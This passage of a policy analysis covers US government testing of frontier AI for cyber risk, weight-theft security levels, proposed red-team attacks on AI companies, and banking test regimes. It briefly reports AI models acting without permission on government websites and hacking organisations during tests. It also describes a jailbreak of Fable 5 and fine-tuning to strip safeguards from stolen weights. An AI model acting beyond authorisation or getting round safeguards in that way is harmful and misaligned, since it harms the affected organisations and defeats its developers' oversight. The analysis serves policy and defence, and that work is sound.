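*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark for testing a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out that the order doesn't define this term, so a developer can't tell from the text whether its model counts. The developer has to ask the government, and may do so while the model is still in development.

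If the model counts, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days because the partners come first, although press reports usually describe the period as 30 days before release. The developer and the government choose the partners together to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for choosing them, although early access could be worth a lot of money.

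The order also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. If three companies' models found the same flaw in a program that hospitals use, the clearinghouse could confirm the flaw once, decide how urgent it is and help distribute the patch.

| Task | Who leads | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA |
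| Classified benchmark and voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | White House offices, NIST |
| Deciding which models count as covered | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA |
| Access to defensive tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities | CISA | White House officials |

NIST has only a consulting role. The order doesn't mention CAISI, although the centre already had agreements with the main developers. The benchmark is much narrower than CAISI's work because it measures only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The order also doesn't call for tests of safeguards or finished products, which the joint tests in 2025 covered.

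Under one clause, nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or any other required permission to release a model. That limit applies only to that section. A later clause expressly preserves officials' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The June withdrawals

On 12 June, the department's export control office ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, and Fable 5, a public version with more safeguards. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off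 both models for everyone that evening.

The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. The Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* describes the finding as a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak. Anthropic replied that other available models could perform the same tasks and that defenders did so routinely. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The government disclosed no specific threat, but an unnamed senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate.

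A narrow jailbreak is a minor finding compared with the results of joint testing. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, so if a narrow one justifies a withdrawal, the government could have withdrawn almost any model. Officials may have had classified evidence, and a small gap in the safeguards is more dangerous when the model is very good at hacking. But other developers could not learn from the episode how large a gap must be to justify a withdrawal.

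Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5. But AISI was running Mythos 5 in its hacking tests by 25 July, so the government presumably made an exception or changed the terms. The Atlantic Council observes that export restrictions often come with a public explanation, but the two sides negotiated this agreement privately and left no guidance for the next company.

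OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* includes both statements.

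### A framework that outsiders can't read

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, officials briefed a handful of technology companies and told them that the framework would stay private. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, some in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing knew too little about the reviews to volunteer for them.

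Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even reveal that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By September, Altman had voluntarily disclosed that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents, as *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on 3 September. The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the National Cyber Director's office refused in early November to produce key documents, despite an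 agreement reached with the nonprofit in September.

In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, still listed basic matters as unknown, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would directly affect joint testing. AISI had already temporarily lost access to some American models in 2026 when the administration blocked foreign testers.

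### The dispute over who runs the testing

In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials had also told the centre to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some people in the administration complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow releases, whoever ran it.

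By October, the White House planned to bring in three senior CAISSI officials, who would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, according to a report that CNA carried. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* said that CAISI officials were now reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

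The end of the published assessments probably matters more to other developers than who CAISI's staff report to, but the two are linked. As a civilian agency, CAISI could share findings with researchers and the public, and analysts doubted that this would continue if security agencies gained more control. CAISI still issues general guidance, but this doesn't include results for particular models.

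### Whether secrecy prevents shared practice

Critics argue that a secret framework can't produce practices that others can use, because a developer can adopt a practice only if it can learn what the testers did and what worked. This is true of practices, but secret testing can still have other benefits. For example, if the clearinghouse distributes a patch, a hospital can install it without knowing which model found the flaw.

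The argument also depends on the framework hiding information that other developers would need, and the evidence for this is strong. *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, published by the Homeland Security News Wire, reports that the government is withholding the evaluation criteria, the names of the companies and trusted partners, and the reasoning behind any decision. Small developers therefore can't rehearse the test, and customers can't find out whether a model passed it or even took it. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but nothing public shows how often they do.

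Developers publish their own safety tests, AISI publishes research, and the ten practices drew partly on CAISI's tests, so the weakest premise is that nobody else can fill the gap left by unpublished government tests. Practices can spread despite the secrecy, but other developers have to take them on trust because they can't see the government tests that would support them.

The White House has not explained why it keeps the framework private, but secrecy is easy to justify, at least for the tests themselves. A realistic hacking test contains real weaknesses, or close copies, and ways to exploit them, so publishing it would help attackers. It would also let developers train their models for the test, which is how old sets of hijacking attacks lost much of their value. Cairncross told a conference in September that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become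 more secure", CyberScoop reported. He was speaking about AI policy in general, but the point applies to a test that exposes a flaw in common software, since defenders need time to repair it.

None of this explains why the definition of a covered model has to be secret. The Homeland Security News Wire article takes a middle position: the government would publish the definitions and criteria but restrict details that could help an attacker. For example, the government could announce that a model is covered if it completes at least three of ten simulated attacks on a company network, without human help and within a fixed computing budget. The ten networks would stay secret, but developers could build imitations to estimate whether their models would be covered before approaching the government. Gray Swan made a similar compromise when it published its contest's scenarios but withheld most of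 the successful attacks.

A public threshold has drawbacks too, because a developer might adjust a model to score just below it, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry American officials. Keeping the test tasks secret makes the adjustment harder, since the developer never sees the exact tasks its model would have to fail. The threshold also seems to reveal little compared with what companies already publish about their models' hacking skills. CAISI released model assessments until June 2026, so the government used to think some results were safe to share.

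### Whether companies can refuse

A developer can legally decline a review, and there is no known case of the government punishing one for doing so. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nonetheless called the order voluntary "in form", and other commentators have expressed much stronger doubts that it is voluntary.

Conner argued in the August Center for American Progress article that the framework is voluntary in name only. In his view, the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one, because the administration sets the standards, influences who gets early access and decides when the public may use a model. The centre is a left-leaning think tank, but critics who favour light regulation reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved its author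 right to warn early about involuntary preapproval. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime".

The evidence is less clear than this agreement suggests. Both June cases came before the framework existed. The export controls followed a jailbreak, and Anthropic already had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department, so the government was not punishing the company for refusing to be tested. Anthropic was also an unusual target because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk in March and the two were still in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the shutdown had more to do with this dispute than with the model. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

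But companies also have to plan for what officials could do. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Companies that sell to the government have a further reason to take part because, as Lawfare pointed out, federal purchasing rules could impose the mandate that the order disclaims.

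The largest American developers probably can't safely refuse the review. They have more freedom under the British arrangement. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September and faced no known penalty. A small American company that has never seen the framework is also free to stay out, mainly because nobody has invited it to take part.

Critics disagree about the remedy. One writer in Just Security thinks a government benchmark is a sound basis for reviewing models and regrets that the review isn't binding. A second article there, *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, describes the order as another example of an administration governing through broad executive discretion. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a binding law could leave companies with more freedom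 in practice than a voluntary scheme with unclear limits.

### What companies will tell the testers

During the joint tests of 2025, Anthropic gave government teams design documents and lists of known vulnerabilities. The worst likely outcome of sharing them was more work for its engineers. Since June 2026, a developer has had to consider that such a list might help justify taking its product off the market. A cautious lawyer would therefore want engineers to fix a flaw before reporting it, put fewer doubts in writing, and answer only the questions the testers ask.

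Companies that take part might also face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming results, the Congressional Research Service told Congress in July in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It also warned that collecting such details in federal systems could make those systems a target. Companies might therefore hand over more documents but be less candid, which would leave testers worse off, because several of the most useful findings in 2025 depended on developers volunteering where their systems were weak.

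There is no direct evidence yet that companies have become more guarded. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted without permission on government websites, even though it had little reason to expect officials to welcome the news. The government could lower the risk by promising that a self-reported flaw will not by itself lead to a withdrawal. Few people outside the government know whether the framework already contains such a promise.

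### The cryptography findings

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies didn't name the algorithms (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

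Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

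Neither company mentions the framework, and both ran their own tests, so the episode can't show how well official reviews work. Still, the government heard about the discovery first and had a say in what everyone else would learn. Even Britain's NCSC heard about it through classified channels from its American partner. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not identify the algorithms. He referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

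Anthropic had handled another discovery differently that same week. It had found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. It shared the results with outside cryptographers and the government, then published them so that others could check them. The difference in treatment is reasonable because Anthropic said the lattice results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, whereas the secret findings concern algorithms that people rely on now.

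Secrecy about the methods is also easier to defend here than in the case of ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI could quickly repair. Organisations can't patch a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics, so they have to replace the algorithm everywhere they use it. Federal agencies have until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems.

Besides withholding the methods, however, the government didn't say whether its warning was connected to the lattice research that had come out two days earlier, and readers couldn't tell. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The NSA could have prevented much of the confusion, without helping any attacker, by adding one sentence that separated its warning from Anthropic's paper. Whitehouse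 made that clarification a day later.

Anyone can follow the main advice to adopt the post-quantum standards, and the two companies plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. But a bank with hundreds of systems doesn't know which of them use the affected algorithms, so it can't replace those first. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators of sensitive networks to remove several unapproved encryption methods but doesn't say whether any of them has a new weakness.

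Once most organisations have switched, the companies could publish their methods at much lower risk. Cryptographers could then test the claim that the new standards don't share the same weaknesses. Neither company has said whether or when it will publish.

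## Attack tests of AI companies' own defences, and the precedent in banking

Neither the US framework's hacking benchmark nor the joint tests of 2025 show whether an intruder could get into a developer's network and copy the model weights. Such a theft would make most of the safeguards irrelevant.

### Why stolen weights defeat safeguards

Some safeguards, such as Anthropic's classifiers, run separately from the model, so a thief who copied only Claude's weights could run Claude without those safeguards. Anthropic also couldn't ban the thief's account, monitor their requests or patch the stolen copy.

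Other safeguards are part of the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Someone who steals the weights can undo this with a small amount of further training (fine-tuning). *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on relatively few examples removed a model's safeguards and left its capabilities intact. A jailbreak gives an attacker much less, because it works on the company's own system, where the company may notice and block it. A thief who has removed the safeguards has a permanently unrestricted copy and can pass it on.

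Running a frontier model takes expensive hardware, so an ordinary criminal might struggle to use stolen weights. A foreign government would have the hardware, and the theft could save it years of research.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND proposed five security levels (SL) in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They defined each level by the strongest attackers that a company could probably stop from stealing its weights.

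| Level | Attackers it should stop | Estimated time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No estimate |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | No estimate |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | About 1 year |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 2 to 3 years |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | At least 5 years, with government help |

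Gekker and colleagues estimated these times, and they think companies can reach SL3 and SL4 with private investment. SL5 would take computers cut off from outside networks at secure sites, help from counterintelligence agencies, and physical protection that a private firm can't arrange alone. Companies also have little commercial reason to pay for SL5, because each extra layer of protection costs more and much of the benefit goes to the rest of society.

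The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable attackers, so even SL5 is no guarantee. The levels also depend on what attackers can do, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), expects AI models to make attackers with modest resources more dangerous. A company could therefore drop from SL3 to SL2 without weakening its defences.

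Some of the weaknesses are much more basic. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own hardware and laptops, but that developers would increasingly keep them inside data centres.

Attackers may also want the techniques and know-how behind a model. A later RAND report extends the five levels to these "algorithmic insights". They are harder to contain than weights, which a company can keep in one guarded place, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

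The 2024 report identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the report. A company can check on paper that it has a defence against each, but it needs somebody to attack the defences to learn whether they work together.

### The proposal for government attacks

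In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues from Irregular, RAND and several other organisations proposed that government cyber agencies attack AI companies' defences with the companies' permission. They argue that commercial red teams can already imitate determined criminals and some state hackers, often at a high price, but that none can fully imitate the strongest states. Intelligence and cyber agencies have their own hacking tools and know how real adversaries work.

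Those advantages also make the tests awkward to run. An agency wouldn't want to reveal its best tools, yet the company has to learn enough about the attack to repair its defences. If the agency used a previously unknown flaw in common software, it would also have to decide whether to tell the software's maker. Doing so would protect everyone who uses the software, but the agency would lose a tool. Gekker and colleagues want the two sides to agree on the scope of a test, the handling of sensitive findings and the repairs.

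They suggest that continuous or nearly continuous attacks may be more valuable than occasional ones. Their model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two inspectors full-time at each operating reactor site. They also recommend "purple-teaming", in which attackers and defenders work through an attack together so defenders can learn from it immediately.

### What a top-tier specification would contain

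The same paper also proposes a written specification for top-tier red-teaming. Gekker and colleagues say that organisations often give red teams too few resources, forbid some kinds of attack, or have no way to ensure that anyone fixes the problems found. A company can then pass a weak test and claim it was demanding.

The specification would set requirements for each class of attacker, including the team's size and expertise, its budget in money and person-years, the length of the test, how much internal code the testers could see at the start, and how sophisticated their malicious software could be. It would also list the permitted tactics, such as deceiving employees, using real or simulated spies and trying to enter buildings. Finally, it would specify when not to tell the company's own security team about the test, so that the test also measures whether the team notices the attack.

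To imitate the strongest states, the testers would begin with an employee's login, a foothold in the network, access to the building and detailed knowledge of the system, all of which a state might gain for itself. This is a sensible way to make up for the shortage of elite testers, because a state might spend months obtaining a foothold that the company can grant. But the test then shows only how well the inner defences hold, not how hard it is to get in, so the testers' report should list everything the company gave them.

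Some targets are specific to AI companies. Testers would attack the systems that run the model for customers, the training process, and the controls on training data and on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They would also check whether an intruder could take over the company's internal AI tools and use them to speed up the attack.

Gekker and colleagues give example repair deadlines of two weeks for urgent flaws and four for high-priority ones. The testers would then attack again to check the repairs, a step OpenAI did not report after the ChatGPT Agent test. The specification would also set out when a finding requires a redesign instead of a patch, and how to handle weaknesses that testers noticed but couldn't exploit.

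### How much support the proposals have

The ranking behind these proposals comes from a small number of people. Researchers invited 30 experts to initial interviews, and five took part. From these conversations the team drew up a list of 60 possible projects, which it later expanded. Fourteen people then scored the projects for importance at a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Another seven experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and researchers searched public sources for existing work. The team combined the results in one formula:

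cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The red-teaming specification had the third-highest cost-effectiveness score, at 1.27, but it is second in the published ranking because the team moved an auditing project to another list. Its importance score was only 18, compared with about 47 for the top project, a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage.

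That score of 18 is also sensitive to a few top marks. Participants gave marks from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one mark of 5 counted for as much as ten marks of 4. If all 14 participants scored the specification, two top marks would account for about 14 of its 18 points. The experts disagreed about it more than usual, with a standard deviation of 1.22 in their original marks, against an average of 0.89 across all the projects. The specification ranked highly because it looked neglected and fairly easy to write, and probably because a few experts thought it very important.

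Government attack tests are part of two broader projects, one on auditing and one on public-private partnerships, which scored about 37 and 39 for importance. The partnerships project also covers public funding and secure data centres, so its score doesn't measure how much the experts valued the attack tests themselves.

Three of the authors could profit from the recommendations because they work at Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security assessments to AI companies and governments. Two of them, Lahav and Omer Nevo, own part of the company. The paper discloses these interests and that Irregular's researchers helped design the study. RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether these interests had influenced the method or the recommendations.

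The conflict matters most for the specification, since a company would probably have to hire a firm like Irregular to meet it. It matters less for government-led tests, which Gekker and colleagues say can be better than commercial ones. They also recommend separating audits from advisory work and rotating the assessors, and Irregular's own business shows why this would help. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, and it did its review with Irregular, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Irregular had found a configuration error in its own test environment around the same time, so a reviewer with no connection to such tests would have been more convincing.

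No government is publicly known to have carried out the kind of attack on a frontier developer that Gekker and colleagues propose. They present it as a project for others to launch or expand. A test may have taken place in secret, and the government and the developer would both have good reasons to hide it, but other developers could learn little from it unless somebody shared the lessons.

### Cathedral's attack on Anthropic

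The security startup Cathedral broke into Anthropic's systems in October 2026. Former staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had founded the company earlier that year. Its researchers tried for several days and failed. They then deployed AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral reported its findings through Anthropic's bug bounty programme.

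The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Some of the messages were from discussions of Anthropic's advanced models, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's report. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. The agents did not get source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude.

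This doesn't show that the weights were safe from the same attackers. Cathedral had shown that it could reach office systems, but breaking through the defences around the weights is a different task. The incident is therefore not enough to place Anthropic on RAND's scale. But internal messages about advanced models might contain some of the know-how that RAND considers especially hard to protect.

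Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems, and of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with normal industry practice. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because there is no full public record of what the agents did.

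The finding itself was useful. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed it and called it serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. Cathedral notified the software's makers, and Anthropic disconnected the affected services until the makers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. Neither company named the products, which was sensible because many other businesses use them.

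But both companies had an interest in how the public understood the break-in. Three federal agencies had recently hired Cathedral for cybersecurity work, and breaking into a well-known company was good advertising. TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* reported that the news came hours after Anthropic had filed to sell its shares to the public. An unnamed senior official said that Cathedral's report had circulated among government agencies and caused concern. Officials therefore learned about a developer's weaknesses from a contractor, with no agreed process for checking the report or deciding who should see it.

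A bug bounty suits a researcher who finds one flaw and stops, but it is a poor basis for a deep intrusion because the company writes one set of rules for everyone and doesn't plan each attack with the people who carry it out. In a planned test, Anthropic and Cathedral could have agreed beforehand which suppliers' products the agents could attack, and asked those suppliers for permission. They could also have agreed how much data the agents could open, what records to keep, who could stop the attack and who would receive the report.

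Anthropic sets clearer rules when it reports flaws to others. For reports it sends from January 2027, it will disclose serious vulnerabilities in other organisations' software after 30 days, down from 90 (Help Net Security, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, 2026). Once a patch is available, it will wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details. The policy covers flaws in software and would not have settled a dispute over conduct inside a company's network. But it shows that people who look for weaknesses can commit to a disclosure timetable before they know what they will find.

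### How the Bank of England tests banks

British regulators have dealt with many of these problems since 2014, when the Bank of England launched CBEST, a programme that tests financial firms with realistic attacks. The Bank developed it with the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and CREST, an industry body for security testers. It was the first scheme of its kind led by a central bank, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Bank of England works with CREST to deliver cyber security framework*.

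CBEST is "threat-led", meaning that specialists first work out who is likely to attack a particular firm and how, and testers then imitate those attackers. An ordinary penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system, may instead cover whatever weaknesses they can find in the time available. The Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, divides a CBEST test into four phases.

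| Phase | Steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Launch, engagement, scoping, procurement | The regulator starts the process; the firm identifies its most important services and hires the specialists |
| Threat intelligence | Direction, intelligence, validation, assessment | Specialists research likely attackers and develop realistic scenarios |
| Penetration testing | Planning, execution, assessment, review | Testers carry out the scenarios and examine how well the firm detects and responds to them |
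| Closure | Remediation, debrief, supervision | The firm plans its repairs and supervisors follow them up |

For example, the specialists might conclude that a criminal group would try to steal an administrator's login and use it to send fraudulent payments. The testers would try the same, stopping before any money moved. They work on the firm's live systems because a copy might lack the forgotten accounts and hasty workarounds that real attackers exploit.

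Only a small control group inside the firm knows about the test in advance, so the security staff have to react as they would to a real attack. The control group can halt the test if it threatens an important service. When the testers are unsure whether a step is allowed, they can ask the control group before taking it.

The firm and its regulators see the detailed results, but other firms don't. The regulators can then check whether the firm carries out its repairs. These checks give the firm a stronger incentive to fix problems than anything described in the published accounts of joint AI testing, where the developer decided what to fix and what to tell the public.

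### How the lessons reach other banks

Each year, the regulators publish common lessons from recent tests without revealing individual firms' results. They said in the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) that they wanted the whole financial sector to benefit. A small lender that has never been tested can therefore learn which defences often fail at larger firms, without attackers learning which banks have those weaknesses.

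The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) states that it introduces no additional regulatory expectations. But regulators also use the findings to set their priorities for supervision, as the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) explains, so a bank that ignores the advice should expect its supervisor to ask about the same weaknesses.

The scheme has not eliminated basic mistakes. The tests behind the 2025 report consistently revealed fundamental security flaws, according to *Threat-Led Cyber Security Testing*, a blog post by Intertek, which is in the testing business. A critic quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called the tests limited assessments of a single point in time, although they had identified 469 successful tactics across 13 tests, or about 36 per test.

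These results suggest that publishing good advice isn't enough to make firms follow it. They don't show that CBEST has failed, because skilled attackers with plenty of time will usually find something, and the tested firms can change from year to year. The critic recommended combining outside attacks with continuous automated checks, which is close to what Gekker and colleagues propose for AI companies.

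### From voluntary tests to European law

In 2018, the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU (threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming), a common framework for tests much like CBEST. National authorities can adopt the framework for their own markets, and a bank that operates in several countries can take one test that the authorities in all of them recognise. The tests have no pass mark, but the tested firm owns the findings and has to produce a plan for dealing with them.

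The EU then made such tests compulsory for some financial firms through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Authorities select the firms based largely on their importance and exposure to risk, and each must normally undergo a threat-led test at least every three years. The test must cover live systems that support critical or important functions. Detailed EU rules require at least 12 weeks of active attacks, followed by a purple-teaming exercise.

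DORA also requires testers to have suitable expertise, a good reputation and insurance against the damage they might cause. A firm may use its own staff under certain conditions, but it must use outside testers for every third test. The large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must always use outside testers.

Afterwards, the firm gives the authority a summary of the findings and its plans to fix the weaknesses. The authority issues an attestation that the test met the requirements, so that authorities in other EU countries can recognise the test. The attestation doesn't certify that the firm is secure, and a firm with many weaknesses can receive one.

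DORA also covers outside technology suppliers, whose software was the weak point in Anthropic's case. If a test includes a supplier's systems, the financial firm must ensure that the supplier takes part. Where a direct test by one customer might harm the supplier's other customers, several financial firms can arrange a joint test. AI companies could write similar terms into their contracts without waiting for a law.

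### What AI shares with banking, and what it lacks

Banking is a reasonable model for testing AI companies in several respects. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) list severe consequences of failure, complex technology and uncertain threats as features common to fields that rely on several layers of defence. Banks and frontier developers both fit that description. They also use much of the same office software, so AI companies can already learn from the banking reports about the kind of ordinary weaknesses that Cathedral exploited.

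The most important difference is the authority behind the test. A British bank's supervisor can ask for a CBEST test and follow up on the repairs, and DORA gives EU authorities a legal basis for ordering similar tests. CAISSI can't compel an AI company to do anything. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models and the infrastructure they run on, but unlike DORA, it doesn't require threat-led attack tests.

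Banks also reveal their weaknesses to authorities that can punish them, so the fear of punishment isn't unique to AI companies. But banks have dealt with their supervisor for years and know its powers, whereas an American AI developer would be letting government hackers into its network only months after the June withdrawals.

Theft is also harder to undo at an AI company than at a bank. A bank can often restore a damaged system, cancel a fraudulent payment or compensate a customer, so testing how quickly it detects and responds to an attack is very informative. An AI company can't recover stolen weights, so detecting the theft a day later would be too late. But weights are very large files, so defenders have a chance to notice and stop the transfer. A test for AI companies should therefore measure how much of a dummy file of similar size the attackers could copy before anyone stopped them.

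Three years between tests would also be far too long for AI companies. Cathedral's agents succeeded in hours after its human researchers had failed for days, and the next generation of models will give attackers better agents. An AI company needs at least some new test attacks whenever its systems or attackers' abilities change in a major way, even if full tests by a government team remain rare.

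Too few people can imitate the strongest attackers. Banks can hire accredited testing companies, which are well suited to imitating criminals. But much of the expertise needed for tests at the top of RAND's scale is inside intelligence agencies, which have other work to do. Commercial teams could handle the tests for SL3 and much of SL4, leaving the agencies free to carry out the attacks that only they can.

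Publishing common lessons would be harder too. The Bank of England can combine results from a large and varied group of firms, but only a few companies build frontier models. If a report described a flaw in one developer's training cluster, informed readers, including attackers, might guess which developer it was. Testers could reduce the risk by combining results from several rounds of tests and publishing only after the companies had fixed the flaws. They could start with common problems, such as excessive permissions and poorly controlled connections to suppliers. Describing these would reveal little about any one company, and smaller developers probably have them too.

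## What a common test method would have to specify

EU rules for banks set a minimum length for attack tests and specify who may carry them out. Nobody has set comparable rules for attack tests on frontier models. Each tester decides what to count, how long to keep trying and which defences to leave on, so two careful tests of the same model can give very different results.

### The guidance so far

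In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU, completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is a guide for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software or a language model can grade. The guide covers these tests in useful detail but leaves out red-teaming, other tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. It therefore does not cover most of the joint tests of 2025 and 2026. The network plans to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

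The network built on NIST AI 800-2, a draft with a similarly narrow scope that CAISI had issued in January. CAISI chose automated tests because they are common and suit organisations that are short of time or expertise. It expected to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of test later. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft reflects CAISI's experience of evaluating frontier models with leading American AI organisations. Joint testing has therefore already contributed to general guidance, though mainly on measuring what models can do.

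AISI's Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, describes the equipment behind a test in five layers: the testing software, the sandboxes, the connection to model providers, the researchers' working platform, and the computing power for running large open-weight models. The testing software is Inspect, which AISI has given away since May 2024 and which now includes more than 200 ready-made tests. AISI reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. Two teams that use the same software will at least record their tests in a similar way, but they can still disagree about how much effort to put into attacking a model.

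### What counts as a success

Testers have used several definitions of a successful attack. In Gray Swan's contest, a hijack counted only if it stayed hidden from the user, whereas AgentDojo counts any completed malicious task. NAAIMES says that evaluators who compare models should always use the same scoring criteria and graders. If a language model does the grading, they should check a representative sample of its decisions against human judgement.

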